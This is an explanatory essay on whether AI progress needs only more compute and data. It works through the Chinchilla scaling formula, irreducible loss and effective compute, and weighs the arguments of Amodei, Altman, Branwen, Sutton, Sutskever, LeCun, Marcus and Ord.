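# Does AI progress need only more resources? How far scaling laws can support the claim

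## What scaling laws say, and what the claim adds to them

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It relates a model's prediction error to the resources used to make the model, namely computing power, data and the model's size. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, these curves have been unusually smooth, and some people conclude from them that further progress in AI needs only more resources. Others think that progress needs new ideas, or that nobody can separate the two. All of them cite the same curves, which measure prediction error, a much narrower thing than progress.

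### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models on web text in which 16.2 billion words made 22.9 billion tokens. Given a stretch of text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one in ten, and zero for a probability of one. A model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better.

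N is the number of parameters, the values inside the model that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, and it can be estimated from N and D. Running the model forward uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in detail for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times what the rule gives.

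### The formula and a worked example

The same team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The term A/N^α is the penalty for a model of finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for a finite amount of training text. E is constant, however large N and D become.

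Chinchilla, the model that the team built to test its law, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule above, that training takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Multiplying both inputs by ten multiplies the compute by a hundred. The size penalty then shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34 to 0.038, the data penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.28 to 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. A hundred times the compute has halved the part of the loss that resources can remove, from 0.25 to 0.12, but lowered the total by only 6 percent. Halving the removable part again would take roughly another hundredfold increase in compute.

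Model size and training data both have to grow. An infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.85, because the data term would not shrink. That is worse than the loss of the model with ten times as many parameters and tokens.

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, far more text than a model of its size would have had under the earlier law of Kaplan and colleagues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. The best way to spend the money also depends on what the developer wants besides low loss. Developers who expect to run a model a great deal, for example, deliberately train a smaller one on much more text, because it is cheaper to run.

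### Irreducible loss

E is the irreducible loss, which remains in the fitted law however much resources increase. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor could not tell which town or year follows the words "she was born in". It would have to spread its probability over the candidates and would incur some loss. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore identify E with the "entropy of natural text". *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives an exact identity in which the expected loss equals the entropy of the next token given its context, plus the average distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the true probabilities and the model's. Better training can reduce only the distance term.

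A *fitted* E may not equal the true entropy. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) treats the two as equal for images, video and mathematics, assuming that an infinitely large transformer (the architecture of most current language models) could model the data exactly. If it could not, part of the fitted E would come from a flaw in the recipe, and a different architecture might remove that part.

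Nobody knows E for text with much precision. Henighan and colleagues couldn't estimate it meaningfully in 2020, even from the largest language models of the time. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the DeepMind data points from a published graph and refitted the same formula. They got E = 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, and a data exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28. The DeepMind team confirmed that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Rounding the printed exponents made the fit even worse. The table shows the example worked out with both sets of values.

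| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published values | Loss, re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 5.9 × 10^27 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

At a hundred times the compute, the published formula predicts a loss of 1.81, just below the lowest loss the re-fit allows for any model of this kind. The two predictions at that scale differ by 0.07, more than half of the improvement the published formula predicts from the extra compute. Curves fitted to much the same data can therefore give very similar losses for existing models but different estimates of how much improvement remains.

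More recently, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of publicly released models and estimates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for contexts of 512 bytes. The best loss under the same settings was 0.638, achieved by Kimi-K2-Base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If the extrapolation is right, the floor is about 7 percent below that model's loss. These figures are in bits per byte, so they cannot be compared directly with the per-token figures above.

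Even when a model's loss is within a few hundredths of its floor, further reductions can matter a good deal to users, at least for images. Henighan and colleagues trained image models up to sizes at which the loss had almost reached its floor, then adapted them to classify photographs. The classification loss kept falling as model size increased, following its own power law.

### From money to ability in three steps

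For more resources to make AI more capable, they have to lower the loss, lower loss has to raise test scores, and higher test scores have to turn into useful work. The DeepMind formula, like the other scaling laws for loss, covers only the first of these steps.

A scaling law applies to a fixed recipe, meaning the whole method used to make a model. The DeepMind runs all used dense transformers, in which every parameter works on every token. They went through less than one full pass of their training data, and the team matched the schedule of the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) to the length of the run. Changing any of these can move the curve. The team found, for instance, that replacing Adam, a standard procedure for updating parameters, with a variant called AdamW lowered the loss of models of the same size. Kaplan and colleagues note that the constants in their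 own law also depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is cut into tokens, and so "do not have a fundamental meaning".

Chinchilla illustrates how loss relates to test scores. DeepMind trained it with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher averaged 60.0 percent and Chinchilla 67.6 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four, including college mathematics, where it scored 32 percent compared with Gopher's 37. The lower loss came with a higher average but did not guarantee improvement in any given subject. Some scores also stay near chance over a range of scales and then rise sharply, a pattern researchers call emergence.

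The step from scores to useful work has the least theory behind it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* considers a firm that will accept only a limited amount of error on some task. If the right output depends partly on somebody's subjective judgement, and the input does not contain that judgement, the task has an error floor of its own. A firm that requires less error than this floor cannot get it through any combination of scaling and richer context. It has to redefine the task so that the subjective part is not automated. This is a theorem about an idealised task, and it would take empirical work to find out how many real jobs have such a floor and how many employers require less error than it allows.

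Public arguments tend to merge the steps. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explains scaling laws with an example in which a model that costs $1 million might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent. Amodei co-wrote Kaplan's paper, so he knows the steps are distinct, and he offers the numbers only as an illustration. But the example goes straight from money to finished tasks and leaves out the loss.

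### What counts as a new idea

Whether progress needs new ideas depends on what one is willing to call an idea, and the candidates differ enormously in size.

The most modest grade is tuning, which means choosing good values for settings such as the learning rate without changing the method. Even a scaling law depends on it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters after trying different numbers of configurations at each size. They saw no law with 4 configurations and could not estimate one reliably with 16. The law was clear but imprecise with 64, and became accurate only with 256. Tuning mattered less in bigger models. The share of configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result grew from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million. Nobody would call tuning a breakthrough,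 but the claim that AI progress needs only more resources assumes that somebody has already done it.

A better algorithm is a step above tuning. It changes the method so that the same result takes fewer resources. Amodei calls this "shifting the curve" and measures it in compute multipliers. A multiplier of 2 means that $5 million now buys what $10 million used to buy. He says the leading companies find multipliers of about 1.2 frequently, about 2 sometimes, and about 10 every once in a while. Some improvements are hard to classify as tuning or as a better algorithm. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculate that the DeepMind team's recommendation of smaller models and more text was worth a factor of 2 to 4 in compute at the frontier of the time. The recommendation changed only the ratio of model size to text and introduced no new mechanism,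 but its gain was comparable to that of a substantial new method.

The largest grade is a new training paradigm, which changes what developers scale. Amodei writes that from 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pre-training, in which models learn to predict large amounts of text. In 2024 companies added reinforcement learning to make models write out chains of reasoning. The model attempts mathematics or programming problems whose answers a program can check, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. At the time, companies spent so little on this stage that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains.

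The grades affect the formula differently. Tuning brings a training run down to the curve that its recipe allows, while a better algorithm lowers the curve. The formula does not cover reinforcement learning on reasoning, because that training aims to solve problems rather than predict the next token of web text. Describing it requires a new curve with a different measure on the vertical axis.

### Effective compute

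To measure progress in hardware and algorithms on one scale, forecasters use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is how many times less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020) gave an early version of this measure in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that by 2019 the best method needed 44 times less compute to match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold over those years, which implies a factor of 25 from better methods.

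Ho and colleagues applied the idea to language models using the DeepMind formula. They replaced N and D with "effective" parameters and "effective" data, each of which grows exponentially with the year of publication when the actual N and D are held fixed. If better methods made every parameter and every token count as 1.5, effective compute would rise by a factor of 2.25 on the same chips. In the worked example, methods that made each count as ten would lower the 70-billion-parameter model's loss from 1.94 to 1.81 with no extra computation, but E would not change. The definition also excludes post-training, and therefore reinforcement learning.

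It also assumes that one number describes an improvement at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calls such progress scale-invariant and contrasts it with scale-dependent progress, where the gain from a method may grow with the compute budget. If the gain depends on scale, "ten times more efficient" is incomplete without the scale it applies to. For example, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a total gain of 7.9 times over an older architecture, the LSTM, at the performance of a small transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, whereas an earlier estimate for a decade of progress was 22,000 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a better algorithm raises capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit it.

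### Three versions of the claim

The claim that AI progress needs only more resources has versions that vary greatly in strength, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weak version of the claim is that a fixed recipe improves predictably with resources. Kaplan and colleagues said nearly this when they wrote that language modelling performance "improves smoothly and predictably as we appropriately scale up model size, data, and compute". Scaling laws are direct evidence that this holds for loss. A person can fully accept the weak version and still think that spending will disappoint, because it covers only one recipe and one measure and includes no prediction about which abilities the recipe will reach.

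The middle version of the claim is that known recipes plus resources will reach a named capability. This version needs all three steps to hold, and the forecaster has to name the capability and preferably a date. For example, Amodei's essay predicts that a system better than nearly every human at nearly every task will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will probably arrive in 2026–2027. His forecast assumes a steady flow of better algorithms, which he guesses were cutting the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year. That counts as "only more resources" if known recipes include the improvements companies find in the ordinary course of business, but not if the recipe has to stay as it was on the day of the forecast. Much of the apparent disagreement about the middle version is about which improvements to include, so a forecast should state which grades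 of idea it assumes.

The strong version of the claim is that new ideas only save money, because an older method would have achieved the same results at a higher price. Effective compute can suggest this, since it expresses every new idea as an equivalent amount of extra computing. But Hernandez and Brown, early users of the measure, tracked the falling cost of *past* capabilities and argued that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than these savings. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, treats effective compute as a useful abstraction but acknowledges that it does not distinguish between making old capabilities cheaper and reaching new ones.

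The strong version could be false, because an old recipe may have a minimum loss that a new one can go below, and then no amount of money would close the gap. It could also be true but useless, because the resources required may be impossible to obtain in practice. By the published formula, cutting the reducible part of Chinchilla's loss to about an eighth of its size by scale alone would take a million times its compute and 1.4 quadrillion tokens of text, and that text would first have to be found. Under the strong version, a method that achieved the same reduction on an affordable budget would only have saved money. Anyone who holds that version therefore needs to estimate the most the world could spend, since an idea that saves more than that amount makes something newly possible.

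## The case that more resources are enough

In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Claims like this rest on four premises. The first is that loss has fallen smoothly over many orders of magnitude of compute, and the second is that models have gained abilities as it fell. The third is that general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten methods built on human expertise. The fourth is that scale or fairly modest changes have overcome obstacles that critics called fundamental. None of this proves that today's methods will be enough, but anyone who expects progress to stall needs to explain why it would stall now, when earlier predictions of a stall were wrong.

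Altman and Amodei both run companies that need investors to believe something like this. Any private evidence they cite warrants more caution than curves that anyone can check.

### The curve that did not bend

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. The loss kept falling along the predicted line for several orders of magnitude beyond the runs of Kaplan and colleagues, although Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, had expected the returns to start failing at around 100 billion parameters.

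Branwen also estimated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and that a thousand times more compute would reduce it to 1.24. The first comparison appears to mix units. The 3.3 is a base-2 logarithm, while the other two figures come from a formula that extends the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, who use natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss is 2.30, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter. The correction strengthens the argument, because this smaller reduction came with a large change in what the model could do, and the formula predicts a further 28 percent reduction from a thousandfold increase in compute. But the formula has no irreducible loss, a floor below which loss cannot fall, and a law that included one would predict a smaller reduction.

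By early 2026 the case covered reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that pre-training was still giving gains and that reinforcement learning now behaved the same way. He said that scores on mathematics contests rose in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of other tasks. Patel objected that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law. The first premise therefore rests on published curves for pre-training, but for reinforcement learning it rests largely on Amodei's account of what he had seen inside Anthropic.

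### Why better prediction should bring ability

A falling loss would matter little if it reflected only better spelling. Branwen explains why it should reflect more by tracing what a model learns as it improves. A model that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings that down to around 5 bits, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model has learned which words tend to occur together, and its sentences start to make sense.

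From there, the remaining gains are tiny and require learning hard things. A model that always matches the pronoun to a named woman beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. Branwen estimates that humans predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, more than 0.4 bits below the models of the time. To close that gap, a model would have to know that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, remember who is dead, and keep track of a dozen people scheming at a dinner party.

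A network could in principle memorise its training data instead, but Branwen argues that memorising is the easier solution only while the data are few. A network can store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take. With enough sums in the training text, the list would take more space than the procedure, and the procedure becomes the easier way to predict. He gives a similar explanation for GPT-3's most surprising ability, which was to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. Amodei told Patel that GPT-2 had a weaker form of this ability. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, in effect doing a poor linear regression.

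Branwen himself never found this argument convincing on its own. It shows that a *perfect* predictor of text would have to understand a great deal, but not that any real model will get close to perfect. The necessary text might not exist, the model might never get past surface facts, or its architecture might be unable to represent abstractions. GPT-3's success changed his mind. Even then, he knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively when such abilities would appear, or who could say which abilities the next fall in loss would bring. The second premise therefore gives reason to expect some new abilities, but little help in predicting which ones.

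The breadth of the training text mattered as well as the amount. Amodei recalls that GPT-1 trained on a narrow body of literary text and generalised badly, and that generalisation began when GPT-2 trained on a broad collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as companies extend it from contest mathematics to code and then to many other tasks.

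### What the Bitter Lesson supports

The third premise comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially, but researchers plan as if they will always have the amount they have today. On that assumption, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't.

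Most researchers in computer chess, for example, had tried to capture how people understand the game. As Sutton tells it, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, and the researchers who had worked on human knowledge took it badly. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites similar evidence from a later study of reinforcement learning, in which general techniques for stabilising training clearly outperformed improvements designed specifically for that field.

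Sutton's examples don't show that AI needs no further methods, though people often cite him as if they did. The general methods he has in mind, as Michael Nielsen observes in his notes on Sutton's essay, are mainly search and learning. People had to invent both, as well as the techniques for stabilising training. One general method also wasn't enough for every problem. The kind of deep search that won at chess never beat the best human Go players, and the programs that eventually beat them added learning.

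Sutton asks researchers to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". This is advice about which ideas to look for, and a laboratory that follows it should distrust a proposal to hand-code what linguists know about grammar and be much more interested in a new way of learning that improves with computation. It implies that no new methods are needed only if the general methods already in use are general enough. Sutton doesn't claim that they are, and he has since become a critic of language models. The support for that premise has to come from the other evidence, which is the loss curves and the record of obstacles that were overcome.

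### Obstacles that dissolved

That record is Amodei's main reason for confidence. He told Patel that critics used to say language models could handle syntax but not meaning, or couldn't reason, and then the models turned out to do code and mathematics very well. He thinks the currently popular obstacle, continual learning, may disappear too. Continual learning is the ability to get better at a job over months of doing it. Patel gave the example of his video editors, who gradually learn his taste and his audience's. Amodei replied that a model can take in a million tokens at once, which might be days or weeks of reading for a person, and that coding agents already learn an unfamiliar codebase this way. Patel answered that a codebase is an unusually complete written memory and that few other jobs have one.

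I am inclined to take this track record seriously, and Amodei doesn't overstate it. He grants that the need for data was real and that the need for continual learning may be too.

Past obstacles were overcome in different ways. Larger models trained on more text got better at handling meaning. The gains in mathematics and code owed much to reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Amodei had earlier described as a new stage of training. Continual learning may be achieved through longer contexts, which he regards as an engineering problem, or through something nobody has tried. The record is good evidence that a well-funded, active field overcomes its obstacles within a few years, but weaker evidence that scale alone overcomes them. It also omits the obstacles that remain.

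One unresolved objection is that models need trillions of tokens of training data, far more words than any person encounters in a lifetime. Amodei calls this a genuine puzzle and guesses that it doesn't matter, because pre-training does some of the work that evolution did for the human brain. If he is right, developers can pay for the extra data and compute without solving the puzzle.

### Who asserts which version

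The best-known advocates mostly hold the middle of the three versions of the claim, that known recipes plus more resources will reach a named capability. They differ in what they count as a known recipe. The table includes *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read forecast by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

| Holder | What the view relies on besides compute and data | Version |
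|---|---|---|
| Sutton | General methods that somebody has to find | None of the three |
| Branwen | A scalable architecture, which he thinks exists | Middle, at times strong |
| Altman | The insights behind GPT-4 and the reasoning model o3 | Weak, stretched from loss to intelligence; later middle |
| Amodei, interviewed by Patel | Broad data, a scalable training goal, numerical stability | Middle, with dates |
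| Aschenbrenner | Steady algorithmic gains and "unhobbling" | Middle, dated 2027 |

Branwen's "strong scaling hypothesis" is, despite its name, the middle version of the claim. It holds that ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour "once we find a scalable architecture". His "weak scaling hypothesis", which he attributes to DeepMind, holds that researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one by one, although each part will then scale. He comes close to the strong version only when he says that recurrent networks, an older architecture, would probably have worked too, and that the advantage of transformers seems to be mostly efficiency.

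Altman's formula includes only resources, but in the same essay he reports that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. He contrasts this with Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6 times a year. Cheaper chips can therefore explain only a small part of the fall, and the rest has to come from better methods, smaller models or thinner margins. In *The Gentle Singularity*, four months later, Altman called the scientific insights behind existing systems hard-won and predicted that they "will take us very far". On this view, ideas were essential, and the field already has most of the ones it needs.

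Amodei's hypothesis, which he dates to 2017 and calls the "big blob of compute", holds that clever techniques matter little compared with about seven factors. Three of these are clearly resources: raw compute, the quantity of data and the length of training. The others are the quality and breadth of the data, a training goal that can scale, and two factors related to numerical stability. Money helps with all of them, but someone also has to work out which training goals can scale, and reinforcement learning on reasoning was a new one. Amodei puts the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 percent, and his hunch, at roughly even odds, is that it will take one to three years. His remaining technical doubt is about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

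Aschenbrenner's argument explicitly relies on better ideas as well as more compute. He claimed that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that believing this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". The lines are compute, algorithmic efficiency and "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), an abstract for a talk, puts growth in each of the first two at about half an order of magnitude a year, so better methods supply half of the growth in effective compute. At those rates, effective compute would grow 10,000-fold in four years. His chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* projects growth of about 100,000-fold, which requires somewhat faster rates.

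He divides past progress into the same parts. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, training compute grew between 2,000-fold and 10,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, while better algorithms contributed a factor of 10 to 100. *Situational Awareness Summarized* puts his estimate for unhobbling at another factor of 100, with very wide error bars. Physical compute accounts for about half of the total, counted in orders of magnitude. His forecast extends the algorithmic trend to 2027, which assumes that researchers will keep having ideas at the past rate, so its success would not show that compute was enough.

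### Spending as the remaining decision

If returns are predictable, the open decisions are how much to spend and how to divide the spending between model size, data, reinforcement learning and test-time compute. This is the most practical form of the case, and it doesn't require the strong version of the claim. In *Abundant Intelligence* (September 2025), Altman proposes a factory that produces a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and imagines that if compute were scarce, people would have to choose between curing cancer and tutoring every student.

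The published Chinchilla formula gives the best split between model size and data for a fixed amount of compute. At that split, one percent more parameters would lower the loss as much as one percent more tokens. A moderately wrong split raises the loss only slightly. If Chinchilla's compute were spent on a model half the size with twice the text, the predicted loss would fall from 1.937 to 1.930. With a model twice the size and half the text, it would rise to 1.954. A split as lopsided as Gopher's raised the loss by about 0.05.

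How much to spend is harder to settle. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, going from $10 billion to $100 billion adds only as much intelligence as going from $1 billion to $10 billion, at ten times the price. Even that rule doesn't follow from the loss law. In the worked example, the second hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss only about half as much as the first. The steps are equal only when measured in halvings of the removable loss, and the law doesn't imply that each halving adds the same amount of intelligence. Altman's case for continued investment also depends on his claim that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If so, value will eventually exceed cost, but he offers no data for the claim.

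Amodei drew a more cautious conclusion from logarithmic returns when Patel asked why Anthropic didn't buy more compute. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for serving customers. Raising the training share to 70 percent multiplies training compute by 1.4, which on a logarithmic scale yields about 15 percent of the gain from a tenfold increase. He suggested that the extra $20 billion might do more good in serving customers or hiring better engineers. The hiring option fits poorly with the view that more resources are enough, because it treats skilled people as an alternative to more chips. Total spending on compute also depends on a guess about demand. A company that bought $1 trillion of compute for a year and took in $800 billion would go bankrupt even if its scaling laws were accurate.

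The allocation reading also needs a common measure of return. Adding parameters and adding training tokens can be compared directly because both lower the same loss. Reinforcement learning and test-time compute are meant to improve problem solving, so a developer has to use the tasks it cares about to compare them with pre-training, and the result may differ by task. The spending options can also change, as they did when companies adopted reasoning training in 2024.

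## The case that new ideas are required

Nearly everyone who thinks AI needs new ideas accepts that loss falls as resources grow, but they question what the lower loss will achieve. Some think today's methods cannot reach human-level ability with any amount of resources, because the methods lack something that compute and data don't supply. Others think the methods might get there, but at such a high cost that looking for a better idea makes more sense. The two claims need different evidence. A model that learned a new job as quickly as a person does would be strong evidence against the first claim. The second depends on budgets, electricity and how much the results are worth.

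### Learning from less

Ilya Sutskever's criticism is awkward for advocates of scale because he helped make their case. He co-wrote the AlexNet paper in 2012, co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. In Patel's November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He said that pre-training will run out of data, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

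In Sutskever's programming example, a model that does very well on hard tests introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings the first one back when the user points out the second. He suggests that this is partly due to how companies choose training tasks. Pre-training uses all the text there is, but people have to design the tasks for reinforcement learning, and they take inspiration, perhaps inadvertently, from the tests on which they want the model to do well. He compares the resulting model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career.

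He doesn't put every improvement in this class. He expects companies to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well the task is going. Without one, a model that makes a mistake early in a long attempt gets no feedback until somebody grades the finished answer. But he concedes that developers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly. By contrast, he thinks nobody yet knows how to make models generalise better.

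The usual reply, which Amodei also gives, is that evolution did much of the learning before any child was born. Sutskever accepts this for vision, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in ten hours partly because they already see so well. But Sutskever rejects it for mathematics and programming, because both are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people learn these quickly and reliably too, they probably have a better general method of learning than current AI models.

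That is a good answer to the idea that evolution supplied specific knowledge. But evolution could still have supplied the general method, and enough training might produce an equivalent inside a model, much as pre-training gave GPT-3 its ability to pick up a task from a few examples. Sutskever also raises the possibility that human neurons do more computing than researchers think. If so, people might need few examples partly because they use more compute on each, which would help the case for scale.

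How much poor generalisation matters depends on the goal. Sutskever imagines superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows little but can learn any job. A system must learn well from limited experience to meet that description. Patel contrasted it with the older idea of AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that can already do every job a human can. A slow learner could meet that definition if its developers could afford to train it for each job separately. Poor generalisation would then make training more expensive, but it would prevent the system from learning a job only where nobody can collect or simulate enough experience.

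Sutskever believes ideas are now scarcer than compute, and that there are more AI companies than ideas. AlexNet needed two graphics processors (GPUs), and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. When Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, Sutskever agreed.

He has a commercial interest in this argument. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion and was pursuing ideas about generalisation that he declined to describe, so outsiders cannot judge them. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and put a system that learns like a human 5 to 20 years away. Shortly afterwards, according to The Decoder (2025), he clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements but something important would still be missing. Stronger models in 2026 are therefore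 consistent with his prediction. To contradict him, a model built with current methods would have to learn an unfamiliar job from about as much experience as a person needs.

### Experience, world models and symbols

Another critic, Sutton, held by 2025 that the missing ingredient was learning from experience. Developers freeze a language model's parameters after training, so nothing the model does in use changes them. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article about companies looking for alternatives, uses driving to illustrate the gap between human and machine learning. The journalist who wrote it passed a driving test after about 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's self-driving system does learn from experience, but it has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. Contest mathematics would be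 a fairer example, because driving relies on eyesight and movement, which Sutskever credits to evolution.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants systems with a world model, an internal picture of how the world works that lets them predict the results of an action before taking it. He objects to making models predict raw data, as a language model does when it predicts the exact next token and an image generator does when it produces every pixel. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into a more abstract form that leaves out unnecessary detail, and makes its predictions in that form. He and his colleagues envisage a second system alongside it that acts, learns from the consequences and applies the lessons to new situations.

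There is some evidence that this can work. A robot running V-JEPA 2, a version that Meta built, moved objects on command that it had not seen before. But planning by simulated action is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, hopes to build the general version.

Evidence that language models *cannot* form adequate world models is harder to find. Branwen argued that predicting text well eventually requires knowing how the world works, and Transformer's article accepts that current models have had to build complex representations to predict so well. Its author sees little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and thinks language models could reach AGI, a loosely defined goal, before any alternative matures. Altman gave LeCun a similar answer in a talk at Stanford. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held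 AI back*, he granted that world models matter for things like robotics, but said the data clearly supported continued scaling. Large companies can also pursue both scaling and world models. Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for "massive generative models that simulate the world", so world models may themselves be scaled up.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 2022 that the measures that improve with scale have not captured "genuine comprehension", an objection he repeats in Fortune (2025). He points out that chatbots beat the Turing test, which was supposed to detect intelligence, by acting paranoid or uncooperative. His remedy, proposed in 2020, is to build explicit cognitive models of the world and to develop neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbols and rules.

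Marcus is right that lower loss is not comprehension. But his argument can't be settled until somebody specifies a test that can't be passed without comprehension, and critics commit to it before a model takes it. His remedy, symbolic structure, is also closer to current practice than it was. Dubach points out in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that leading laboratories now connect language models to Python interpreters and other classical symbolic tools. If those tools count as symbolic structure, Marcus was right that models needed it, but current methods already include it. The need for symbolic rules inside the model, if that is what he means, remains unproven.

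Marcus has not softened his view that scaling alone is not enough. In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* (March 2026), he counted disappointing results at Meta and xAI as two more failed experiments in pure scaling.

### What each step costs

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the scaling laws but thinks they show that adding compute is an inefficient way to reduce loss. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he starts from the law of Kaplan and colleagues, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Each equal reduction in loss also takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before. Going from a loss of 6 to 5 takes 38 times as much compute, from 5 to 4 a further factor of 87, and from 4 to 3 a further factor of 315.

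Ord finds strictly logarithmic returns, as in Altman's formula, in OpenAI's results for its reasoning model o1. The model's accuracy on a mathematics contest for strong high-school students rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. When a method needs exponentially more compute for steady gains, computer scientists usually take this as a sign that it is close to brute force. Ord sees a similar pattern in the history of GPT models. GPT-3 was a noticeable leap over GPT-2, and GPT-4 over GPT-3, but each leap took about 70 times the compute of the previous model.

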